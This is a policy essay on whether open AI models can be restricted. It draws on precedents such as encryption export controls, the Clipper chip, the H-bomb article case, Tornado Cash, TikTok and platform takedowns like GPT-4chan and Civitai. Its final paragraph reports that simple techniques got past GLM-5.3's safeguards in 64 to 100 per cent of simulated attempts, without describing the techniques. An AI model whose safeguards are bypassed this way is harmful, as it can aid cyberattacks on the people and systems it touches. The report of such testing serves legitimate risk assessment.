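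The alliances in election spending differ from those over open models. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums but cannot donate to candidates' campaigns. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others, and it supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Andreessen Horowitz was among the first signatories of the letter defending open models, while Brockman's company, OpenAI, reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models. They could fund the same committee because both oppose a patchwork of strict state laws.

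Anthropic is on the other side of that dispute. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Meta has funded its own super PACs to help state politicians who are friendly to the AI industry.

Brockman also gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to Forlini. The gift may have helped OpenAI get its views heard, but there is no public evidence that he asked for restrictions on open models in return. Lobbying records cannot settle the matter either, because American companies must disclose the bills and topics they lobbied on but not which side they took.

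## How governments treated earlier technologies they feared

Many people who expect governments to restrict open models reason that governments restrict what they fear. Since the 1940s, officials have feared and tried to restrict several things that people could copy or publish, including encryption software, hydrogen bomb designs and files for printing guns. Some of the restrictions have lasted for decades, while others failed within months.

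### How export rules kept encryption weak

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, governments and armies had nearly all the good methods. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely even if they have never met to agree on a key. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000), the agency hoped an expert committee would recommend legal limits on research, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send NSA their papers for comment.

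Officials had much more success with export controls. They classed all encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a separate licence for each product and customer. Americans could legally use strong encryption at home, but few products offered it. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and making a strong version for Americans and a weak one for foreigners was expensive, especially when the two had to work together. Most companies therefore sold everyone the weak version. Anthropic faced a similar problem in June 2026, when it switched off two models for everybody because it could not separate foreign users from American ones.

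In 1992 NSA agreed to quick approval for some products with keys of up to 40 bits. An ordinary computer of the time could find a 40-bit key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key, the length in the government's own encryption standard, would have taken about 65,000 times as long, or more than 5,000 years. Even 40-bit encryption could hurt NSA if enough people used it, because the agency's equipment had a fraction of a second to select which messages to record and could not sort the ones it was unable to read.

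By then a programmer named Philip Zimmermann had already released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It used much longer keys than the rules allowed, and copies soon spread abroad. A federal grand jury investigated Zimmermann, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without explaining why. Diffie and Landau suspect that a book influenced the decision. MIT Press had printed PGP's source code, the form of a program that people write and read, in a typeface that was easy to scan back into a computer. Officials did not try to stop the book, and prosecuting Zimmermann for distributing the same text electronically would have been awkward.

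### The Clipper chip

On April 16, 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip. It would give telephones 80-bit encryption, which was stronger than almost anything else on the market, but the government would keep a copy of every chip's key. Two agencies would each hold half of each key and release their halves to investigators with legal authorisation. Adoption was voluntary, but officials planned to buy so many Clipper phones that the chip would become the standard.

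*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how privacy campaigners, cryptographers and companies such as Apple, IBM and Microsoft united against the Clipper chip. The government asked for public comments, and two of the 320 it received were positive. In a March 1994 poll, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that sophisticated criminals would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. People now make the same objection to bans on open models.

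The government adopted the standard for its own use anyway. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could defeat the surveillance feature. Each encrypted call carried a block of data that investigators needed to obtain the key. Blaze found that a user could try fake blocks until the chip accepted one, and then use Clipper's strong encryption without giving the government access. The proposal had already attracted few buyers, and Blaze's finding ended it.

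### Bernstein and the retreat of 1996 to 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. He sued after the State Department told him that he needed a munitions licence, even for his academic paper. The department later dropped the requirement for the paper.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit appeals panel sided with Bernstein. They held that the export rules were a prior restraint on speech, because he needed permission to publish and officials had "boundless discretion" to refuse it. Officials could deny a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but there was no deadline if they referred the application to the president, and no court could review the final decision.

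The judges were more cautious than the people who often cite the case as proof that code is speech. They stressed that programmers write source code for other people to read. One of the two judges in the majority also saw merit in the dissent and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case, according to the Internet Library of Law and Court Decisions. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened because the government changed the rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. In 2000 a different appeals court also held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, and that ruling stands.

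One law professor told NTIA in 2024 that AI companies might rely on *Bernstein* to challenge export controls on weights. The companies would first have to overcome the objection that weights, unlike source code, are not meant for people to read.

The administration had begun to retreat well before the ruling. In 1996 a National Research Council panel, 13 of whose 16 members had security clearances, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Later that year President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's milder export list. For the next two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that would let investigators recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a purpose-built machine to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Two months later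 the administration let companies export 56-bit products without making that promise.

A bill to loosen encryption export controls further, known as SAFE, passed five committees of the House of Representatives in 1999. Before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would make similar changes itself. Because it acted through regulation rather than legislation, the administration could tighten the rules again later. Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review. They still had to report some exports, and officials could review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

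The US government gave in on encryption exports for several reasons. Online shops and banks needed encryption, and foreign companies were ready to sell it to them. Programmers abroad could add it to open-source software that had left the United States without it. The armed forces wanted to buy cheap commercial products, but export rules kept the security of those products too weak for military use. Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

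Divisions inside the government also weakened support for the controls. Officials had justified them publicly by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, so their proposals came to suit police with court orders. The NSA wanted to scan foreign communications in bulk, and Diffie and Landau say the intelligence agencies lost enthusiasm as the proposals stopped meeting that need. When Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption after the attacks of September 11, 2001, neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him.

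### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had found the information in public sources. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy wanted to stop him, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment it is created.

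In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin ordered *The Progressive* magazine not to publish the technical parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected later, while wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war, a difference he called a "disparity of risk".

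His argument closely resembles the case for restricting open models before release, and both have the same weakness, which is that other people may already have the information. The magazine returned to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to argue that the article's three main ideas were already public, but Warren kept the order in place. In September a small newspaper in Madison published a letter in which Charles Hansen, a programmer, had worked out much of the same material. The Justice Department dropped its case the next day. By then the magazine had spent six months and $150,000 on the case, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*.

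Diffie and Landau think the government gave up because it would have lost on appeal. No higher court ruled on the question, and the law on nuclear information is still in force nearly half a century later.

### Secret patents

Secrecy orders on American patent applications are less famous but have worked much better. If a defence agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue an order that forbids the inventor to disclose the invention and withholds the patent for as long as the order lasts. Breaking an order can lead to two years in prison.

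At the end of September 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in force, 556 more than four years earlier, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Officials imposed 356 new orders in the 2024 financial year, 168 of them at the Navy's request, and lifted 40. In 2007 the Federation noted that nobody had successfully challenged the constitutionality of the orders imposed on private inventors.

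The policy began during the First World War. The Patent Office used it far more heavily in the Second, issuing about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued one for about every 5,000. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) tested whether the wartime orders kept inventions secret by taking new technical terms from the titles of secret patents and looking for them elsewhere. The terms rarely appeared in other patents or the wider literature until the war had ended and officials had lifted most of the orders.

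Companies that received many secrecy orders shifted their patenting to other fields, and some stopped applying for patents for a while. Later inventors were less likely to cite patents that had been secret for a long time, apparently because nobody had built on them while they were hidden. If a government managed to keep a powerful open model secret, researchers might likewise be unable to build on it.

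Patent secrecy works partly because inventors bring their inventions to the government before publishing them. Many inventors also work for the government or depend on it. Between 2020 and 2024, only 76 of the 674 new secrecy orders applied to private inventors, and none did in 2024. Companies such as Meta have their own customers and lawyers, so a government that can keep its contractors' inventions secret may still fail to stop such companies from publishing a model.

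### Files for 3D-printed guns

In 2013 a Texas company called Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered the company to take them down under the export rules that had once covered Bernstein's program. The company sued. In 2018 the Trump administration settled by agreeing to let it publish the files, but several states objected and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement.

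The administration later moved most gun exports to the Commerce Department's rules, which exempt published technology. It made an exception for gun files that are ready for a 3D printer, which remain controlled even after someone posts them online. Lawyers who want to control open weights can cite this as a precedent for narrowing the exemption, though it covers only one kind of file, which has little commercial value.

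New Jersey went further in 2018 and made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers. Delaware and California also passed laws against distributing them. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, challenged the New Jersey law as a restriction on speech.

On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled against them. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes a new five-factor test for deciding when the First Amendment protects computer code. The judges accepted that it sometimes does, but found that the company had not given enough detail to show that its files expressed anything. In April, they refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). The company has asked the Supreme Court to take it, and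 the New Jersey law remains in force for now (The Firearm Blog, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*).

Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, from a group that supports gun control, treats the ruling as confirmation that states may restrict gun files. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) complains that the judges relied on technicalities. The second description is closer, since the judges faulted the complaint and did not hold that all gun files lack protection. But the court's test could still hurt anyone who wants to publish model weights, because they would have to show what the file expresses before a judge would consider whether the restriction is justified.

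New Jersey's law has survived for eight years, but its effect is hard to measure. Thousands of people had the Liberator files before the state acted, and they can still copy them. The law probably deters companies and websites more than it deters people already willing to make an illegal gun.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is software that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. Users pay into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, so an outsider cannot easily match the deposit with the withdrawal. On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury put it on the sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with it. The Treasury said people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen.

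GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where the developers kept the source code, removed the code and suspended their accounts the same day, although the Treasury had not ordered it to. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, posted a copy on GitHub so that his students could study it. In September the Treasury explained that the sanctions did not prohibit Americans from copying, publishing or discussing the code, and GitHub restored it. A vague rule had led a cautious company to remove more than the government required, as private platforms have often done.

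Critics compared such measures to the fight over encryption. *The Crypto Wars and the Future of Financial Privacy* (2023) argues that the same privacy tools that help North Korea launder money also let Russians donate to Ukraine without being identified. Six users sued over the sanctions, and Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, funded their lawsuit.

In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, ruled for the plaintiffs on narrow grounds. The Treasury can block foreigners' property, but some of Tornado Cash's programs run on a public blockchain where nobody, including the people who wrote them, can change or remove them. The judges decided that something nobody can own or control is not property, and they did not rule on free speech. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, 31 months after imposing them.

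The government could still punish people who had built the software. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, though it could not agree on two more serious charges. A Dutch court had already sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering.

Someone who has downloaded an open model owns a copy and can delete it, so the Fifth Circuit's reasoning may not protect the model from sanctions. But the reasoning does show that an old statute may not cover software that runs without its maker. Officials can still prosecute makers who live in a country that will arrest them, but that is unlikely to help the United States against developers in Beijing.

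### The TikTok law

American officials feared that China could use TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, to collect data on Americans or influence what they saw. President Trump tried to ban it in 2020 with emergency economic powers. Judges blocked the ban, partly because Congress had exempted "informational materials" from those powers. Peter Harrell uses the same exemption to argue that the government may be unable to block downloads of open models.

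Congress then passed a law specifically requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business within 270 days, and President Biden signed it in April 2024. An earlier version had passed the House by 352 votes to 65. If ByteDance did not sell, app stores could no longer distribute the app and cloud companies could no longer host it, or they could be fined up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the largest possible fine was $850 billion. On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, ruling that the concern about data collection was reason enough.

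TikTok shut down in the United States late the next day, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. The service came back online within hours, after Trump promised to delay enforcement. By then he opposed a ban and credited TikTok with helping him win young voters. On January 20, his first day back in office, he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he later extended the delay repeatedly. Apple and Google restored the app to their stores in February, after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face penalties.

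In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the American service, and ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. The law may have helped bring about that sale, so it did not fail completely. But Congress had passed the ban and the Supreme Court had upheld it, and for a year the president did not enforce it and most users never noticed it. This suggests that a president may be able to leave a law unenforced even when he cannot repeal it.

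The case also shows that the government can make software less useful without seizing any copies. People with TikTok on their phones kept the app, but it didn't work without ByteDance's servers. Most people who use Kimi K3 also depend on servers, but anyone can run those servers, so the same method would be less effective against it.

### Britain's offence for abuse image generators

The closest precedent for banning an AI model is Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent in April 2026. The act makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool "made or adapted" to create sexual abuse images of children. The definition of a tool covers programs, electronic files and online services. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

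Offenders have been training ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the results. The law already banned the images but not the models. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that investigators from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found a web page linking to models that could imitate 128 named victims. They also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before.

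The offence bans possession, the strictest restriction in the table at the start. A democracy has therefore already passed a law against having certain model weights on a hard drive, although the offence had not come into force by late August 2026. The act also covers British companies and citizens who commit the offence abroad. A site that unknowingly stores such a model for a user is not liable if it removes the file promptly after learning what it is.

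Parliament could do this with little opposition because the offence is narrow. The Home Office says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, and nobody has a lawful business selling these models. The definition excludes a general image model that could be misused, unless somebody made or adapted it to produce abuse images. It would be harder for a court to decide about a model if a user had removed all its filters without specifically intending to make such images.

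Many proposals for controlling AI would miss the models that offenders use to make abuse images. NTIA noted in 2024 that these models have well under 10 billion parameters, the minimum size for a model to count as potentially dangerous in its report. A rule based on a model's purpose can therefore cover harms that a rule based on size would miss. Such a rule is much harder to write for a general model that can both repair a hospital's network and attack it.

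### Which restrictions lasted

The table compares the cases on five features. It treats encryption before and after 1990 separately, because conditions changed so much.

| Restriction | Ease of copying | Commercial demand | Availability abroad | Protection from courts | Visible harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports before 1990 | Low for most devices | Low at first, then growing | Limited | Untested | Little | Lasted about 40 years |
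| Encryption exports in the 1990s | High | Very high | Wide | Some wins, one later withdrawn | Little | Mostly gone by 2000 |
| The hydrogen bomb article | High once printed | Low | Four other countries had the bomb | None before the case ended | None yet | Collapsed after six months |
| Secret patents | Low, since few people see them | Low for most | Varies | No successful challenge by 2007 | Little | Still in force |
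| 3D-printed gun files | High | Low | Wide | Weak so far | High | New Jersey law in force since 2018 |
| Tornado Cash | High | Moderate | Wide | Strong, on the meaning of "property" | High | Lifted after 31 months |
| TikTok | The app is easy to copy, the service is not | Very high | Wide | None in the final case | Little | Unenforced for a year, then a sale |
| Abuse image generators | High | None that is lawful | Wide | No challenge yet | Very high | Passed in 2026 |

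Ease of copying only partly explains which restrictions lasted. Anyone can copy a file for making a gun or a program that generates abuse images, yet the laws against them have survived or passed easily. A law can remain in force even if many people break it, and that may be enough for a government that wants to punish a few offenders.

Commercial demand better explains which restrictions lasted. Those that did mostly covered things that few legitimate companies wanted to sell. The two that would have lost companies the most customers, on encryption in the 1990s and on TikTok, did not last. Encryption is the best evidence because demand for it rose sharply while its basic purpose and officials' fear of it changed little. This evidence is not conclusive, because copying also became easier and foreign competitors appeared in the same decade.

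The *Progressive* case is an exception. The order failed because the government could not identify everyone who was able to publish, and a single stranger with the same information was enough to defeat it. Commercial demand does not explain the failure, since there was no great market for hydrogen bomb articles. Foreign availability does not explain it either, since the letter came from California.

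Protection from the courts mattered less than the fame of *Bernstein* suggests. The Tornado Cash sanctions were the only restrictions that judges ended directly, and they did so by interpreting a statute that Congress could amend. The administration gave up most encryption controls under pressure from industry and Congress as well as the courts. TikTok stayed online despite losing in the Supreme Court.

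Visible harm seems to help a government pass narrow criminal laws, but it was not enough to keep the Tornado Cash sanctions in place. Officials managed the longest-lasting restrictions out of public view, with almost no visible harm to point to. The NSA, for example, could not easily publicise the intelligence it would lose to encryption without revealing what it could read.

General-purpose open models resemble encryption in the 1990s on most of these features. Startups build products on them, foreign developers publish them, and they have done limited harm so far. That makes a lasting general ban unlikely in the United States unless the harm becomes much worse. An open model adapted for a single criminal purpose is more like Britain's abuse image generators and will be much easier for governments to outlaw.

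### Why the famous cases mislead

Counting only the well-known cases would make restriction look hopeless, because failed restrictions get more attention than successful ones. The disputes over PGP, the Clipper chip and *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article are memorable because people defied the government and won. Histories of free speech cover the *Progressive* case but not the more than 6,000 secret patents.

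An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose governments impose 100 restrictions, of which 70 succeed and 30 fail. If writers cover 80 per cent of the failures and 10 per cent of the successes, a reader will find 24 failures and seven successes, which suggests a failure rate of 77 per cent when the true rate is 30 per cent.

Histories of encryption controls can also be skewed because some of the people who wrote them opposed the controls. Diffie testified to Congress against the Clipper chip, and Kehl and colleagues wrote their history to discourage a new round of controls. Even so, Diffie and Landau say that export controls worked for the first forty of their fifty years, a period people tend to forget.

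A restriction that nobody tries to break is also weak evidence that the same restriction would work on Moonshot or Meta. Encryption controls may have looked successful in the 1950s mainly because few private buyers wanted encryption. Secret patents mostly involve inventors who already have ties to the government.

The choice of which technologies to study also creates a bias. The table includes only cases in which a government acted, so it cannot show how often governments fear a technology and leave it alone. A fair test would list technologies that worried officials and then check which ones they restricted. Even the history of encryption includes examples of restraint. American officials never made a serious effort to get Congress to ban its use within the United States, and Gregg's proposal failed when fear of terrorism was at its height.

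### What officials wanted, and whether they got it

A failed restriction is still evidence that officials wanted to restrict a technology. Officials spent years trying to keep encryption weak before their defeat in 2000. When one method failed, they often tried another, moving from export limits to the Clipper chip and then to key recovery, or from sanctions on Tornado Cash to prosecuting its developers. The failure of earlier restrictions therefore does not show that governments will not try to restrict open models.

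In most of these cases, the agency responsible for a danger tried to restrict the technology, usually with a power it already had. NSA, the State Department and the Treasury all did this. Other parts of the government had different priorities, and they often won when enough companies or voters wanted the technology. The Commerce Department was more open to exports than NSA was, Congress pushed for looser encryption rules, and Trump wanted TikTok to stay.

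A government can also lose interest in restricting a technology while it still has the power to do so. Trump wanted to ban TikTok in 2020 but had no law that let him do it. He no longer wanted the ban by 2025, when he had such a law and the Supreme Court had upheld it.

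## How platforms and payment companies have removed tools and models

A website can remove a model under its own terms of service, while a government needs a legal power to do so and may have to defend it in court. Websites and app stores usually remove things for one of four reasons: the item breaks their own rules, someone makes a legal demand, officials put pressure on them, or their payment company objects. The reason for a past removal helps predict what might make the same company remove an open model.

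### GPT-4chan

According to The Gradient, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released a video on June 3, 2022, about GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on more than three years of posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racist abuse. He had let the model post about 30,000 messages on 4chan, and he published its weights on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face limited access to Kilcher's model within days and then blocked downloads, though no law required it to. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. The company was still working out how to review such models, and at first it was willing to keep this one online if Kilcher added more warnings and made it harder for less technical people to use.

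There was also a scientific reason to keep the model available. GPT-4chan did better than OpenAI's GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model gives truthful answers, and other researchers needed the weights to investigate why.

More than 1,000 people had downloaded GPT-4chan before Hugging Face blocked it, or more than 1,400 according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*. Some of them posted copies elsewhere, so the block made the model harder to find, but anyone determined to get it still could. A few days of bad publicity were apparently enough to prompt the block, which came before the main protest from the field, a statement that hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed after June 21.

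### Civitai and the card companies

Civitai is a site where people share models for making images and videos. Many are small add-ons that teach a larger model to depict a particular person or style. In spring 2025, payment companies pressed the site to remove some of its pornography. Civitai banned content showing incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped users from earning money on content that depicted real people.

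Civitai lost its card service despite these concessions. On May 20, it announced that its card processor would leave on May 23, and Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) adds that the processor left a day early without warning. On May 22, the site announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, even innocent ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) explains that specialist payment companies required this before they would continue negotiating, and that Civitai had to finish the removals within the week.

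Civitai partly blamed new laws in the United States and Europe for its ban on content depicting real people, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The laws may have contributed, but they do not explain the one-week deadline, and laws against sexual deepfakes do not explain why the ban covered ordinary portraits.

Payment companies have so much influence because losing card payments can cost a site far more than removing the models they object to. Suppose a site earns $10 million a year, including $9 million paid by card, and models of real people bring in $500,000 of the total. Keeping those models could cost the site $9 million, so the owners will ban them and lose the $500,000, even if they see nothing wrong with the models. Tensor.Art, a similar site, faced the same pressure in July 2025 and "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models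 of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025).

Civitai's users saved models before they disappeared, organised an archive and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The ban may still have had an effect, because few casual users will search for an archive. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that a small number of models produce a disproportionate share of pornographic AI video, and that people get variants of those models mostly from a few sites, including Civitai. A ban by one of these sites can therefore inconvenience many people.

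### Rules on sexual deepfakes

Hugging Face prohibits sexual content "created without explicit consent", which covers the models that Civitai's users moved there. GitHub has a more detailed rule for software, banning projects that are designed for making sexual images of people without their consent, or that even suggest this use. It judges each project in context, looking at how its developers configure and advertise it, what the documentation says and which sites it links to. A general image generator can therefore stay on GitHub even though someone could misuse it, but an add-on advertised for undressing a named actress cannot.

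Hugging Face often enforces its rule only after journalists complain. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* identified dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, and the company removed some of them. Eleven months later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found one user with more than a dozen such tools aimed at public figures, including sitting members of Congress. Most of the users from the first investigation still had accounts.

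A European nonprofit then tested the site's Spaces, which are pages where visitors can run a model without downloading it. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools undressed a woman in an AI-generated picture when asked. The researchers also put up a fake editing tool that collected requests without producing images. It received 1,081 requests in a week, and 73 per cent were sexual. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that only 3 per cent of the Spaces it audited showed any evidence of moderation.

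This is worse than failing to delete a file because Hugging Face provides the computers that run Spaces, so it could check requests or shut a tool down for everyone.

Two days after the audit came out, a member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face to ask how it had reviewed such tools before making them public. An official can pressure a company this way without issuing an order.

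### youtube-dl

A legal demand can get software removed even faster than bad publicity can. youtube-dl is a free program for downloading videos from YouTube and other sites. On October 23, 2020, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, complained to GitHub that the program broke a law against tools for getting around copy protection. The RIAA pointed out that the program's tests used songs by Taylor Swift and other stars. GitHub removed the project and 17 copies the same day.

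People quickly posted youtube-dl's code elsewhere, and one user attached it to the page where GitHub publishes takedown requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation then argued for the developers that the program obtains videos in much the same way as a web browser and breaks no encryption. GitHub restored the project on November 16, after 24 days. It also promised to have lawyers and technical experts review future complaints of this kind, and it set up a $1 million fund to help developers defend themselves.

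GitHub removed youtube-dl before properly examining the complaint, much as it did with the Tornado Cash code in 2022. A host risks liability if it leaves disputed software up and usually risks little by taking it down, so even a weak complaint can keep software offline for a few weeks. The developers got youtube-dl back because a well-known organisation made a good legal argument for them.

### Apps that governments wanted removed

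In October 2019, Apple approved HKmap.live, an app that protesters in Hong Kong used to track the police. *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, criticised Apple for this, and Apple removed the app within two days. Apple said people had used the app to ambush officers and that it had checked this with a Hong Kong police unit. The developers kept the website running, so protesters with iPhones could still see the map.

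Russia used more direct threats in 2021. Allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny had made an app for Smart Voting, a scheme that told people which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party's. Russian officials demanded the app's removal for weeks and reportedly threatened to prosecute Apple's and Google's employees in Russia. Both companies gave in and removed it on September 17, the first day of voting, when voters needed it most. Navalny's team still had other ways to publish its recommendations.

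Hugging Face may have tried to avoid offending Beijing too. 404 Media reported in 2023 that it had removed models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but not similar models of Joe Biden. A few weeks earlier, the company had confirmed that China was blocking its site.

American officials have since also pressured Apple. The app ICEBlock let people report sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers and alerted other users within five miles. Apple's lawyers reviewed it for five weeks before approving it in April 2025, according to Axios' *ICEBlock creator sues Trump officials over Apple ban* (2025). Trump officials began threatening prosecution after CNN covered the app in June. Apple removed it on October 2, when it had more than a million users by its developer's count.

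404 Media's *ICEBlock Owner After Apple Removes App* reported that Justice Department officials had pressed Apple to remove ICEBlock on the orders of Attorney General Pam Bondi. Apple told developers that law enforcement had informed it of guideline violations, and AppleInsider reported that Apple cited a rule against defamatory, discriminatory or mean-spirited content. Google removed a similar app called Red Dot, and Meta took down a Facebook group that reported ICE sightings in Chicago.

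App stores have more control over access than sites that host model weights. Most iPhone users in the United States can install apps only from Apple's store, and ICEBlock had no Android version, so new users had no way to get it when Apple removed the app. If a site removes an open model, people can still download the same files from any other site that has them.

### When a request becomes a threat

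The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so Hugging Face may remove a model for almost any reason. A legal problem arises if a government official forces it to. Informal pressure of this kind is called jawboning, and the Supreme Court decided two important cases about it in 2024.

The first was *NRA v. Vullo*. The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, said that New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it. It alleged that she had told Lloyd's of London she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but may not threaten them with government action to punish or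 suppress the group's speech.

Judges look at the whole context to decide whether an official persuaded a company or coerced it. They consider the official's wording and tone, whether she had power over the company, whether the company understood her as making a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. The NRA won on the principle but did not get damages from Vullo. In 2025 an appeals court held that she was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

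*Murthy v. Missouri* shows how hard it can be to bring such a case. Two states and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's requests that platforms remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had no right to sue for an order against the officials, and did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts, and the plaintiffs had not shown that government pressure caused particular removals or was likely to cause more.

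The ICE cases depend on the same two points. Joshua Aaron, ICEBlock's developer, sued the officials but not Apple in December 2025. Michigan Public (2025) noted that the lack of direct evidence that officials had threatened Apple, rather than merely persuaded it, could weaken his case. However, Bondi had told Fox News that her department demanded the removal, and officials posted about the Facebook group's removal on social media. Such boasts help a plaintiff show that the government caused a removal. IBTimes UK's *Federal Judge Rules Against Trump Administration in ICE App Censorship Case* reported that a federal judge ruled against the administration in April 2026 in a separate lawsuit over the Facebook group and an app called Eyes Up. By then, both had been offline for about six months.

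Under these rulings, officials remain largely free to ask a host to remove an open model. CAISI, which tests models but cannot punish websites, could send Hugging Face its results on a dangerous model and argue for removing it. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, so the bureau that licenses chip exports will have power over the site's owner. The same request would look more like a threat if it came from that bureau and mentioned Nvidia's pending license applications.

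Anyone who sued over such a threat would have to persuade a court that weights count as speech. They would also have to show that Hugging Face would have kept the model without the threat, which would be difficult if the model arguably broke one of the site's own rules. Moonshot, as a foreign company, probably could not bring such a case, and its American users might not qualify to sue either. In *Murthy* the justices said that people who want to receive someone else's speech need a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. A startup that had built its product on Kimi K3 might meet that test, but someone merely curious about the model probably would not. Hugging Face would have the strongest claim, but if it had already given in to an official, it might not want to fight that official in court.

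### Capable open models in 2026

The closest thing in 2026 to a major host removing a capable open model involved Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that in September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work at Anthropic, which sells closed models, and they found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts.

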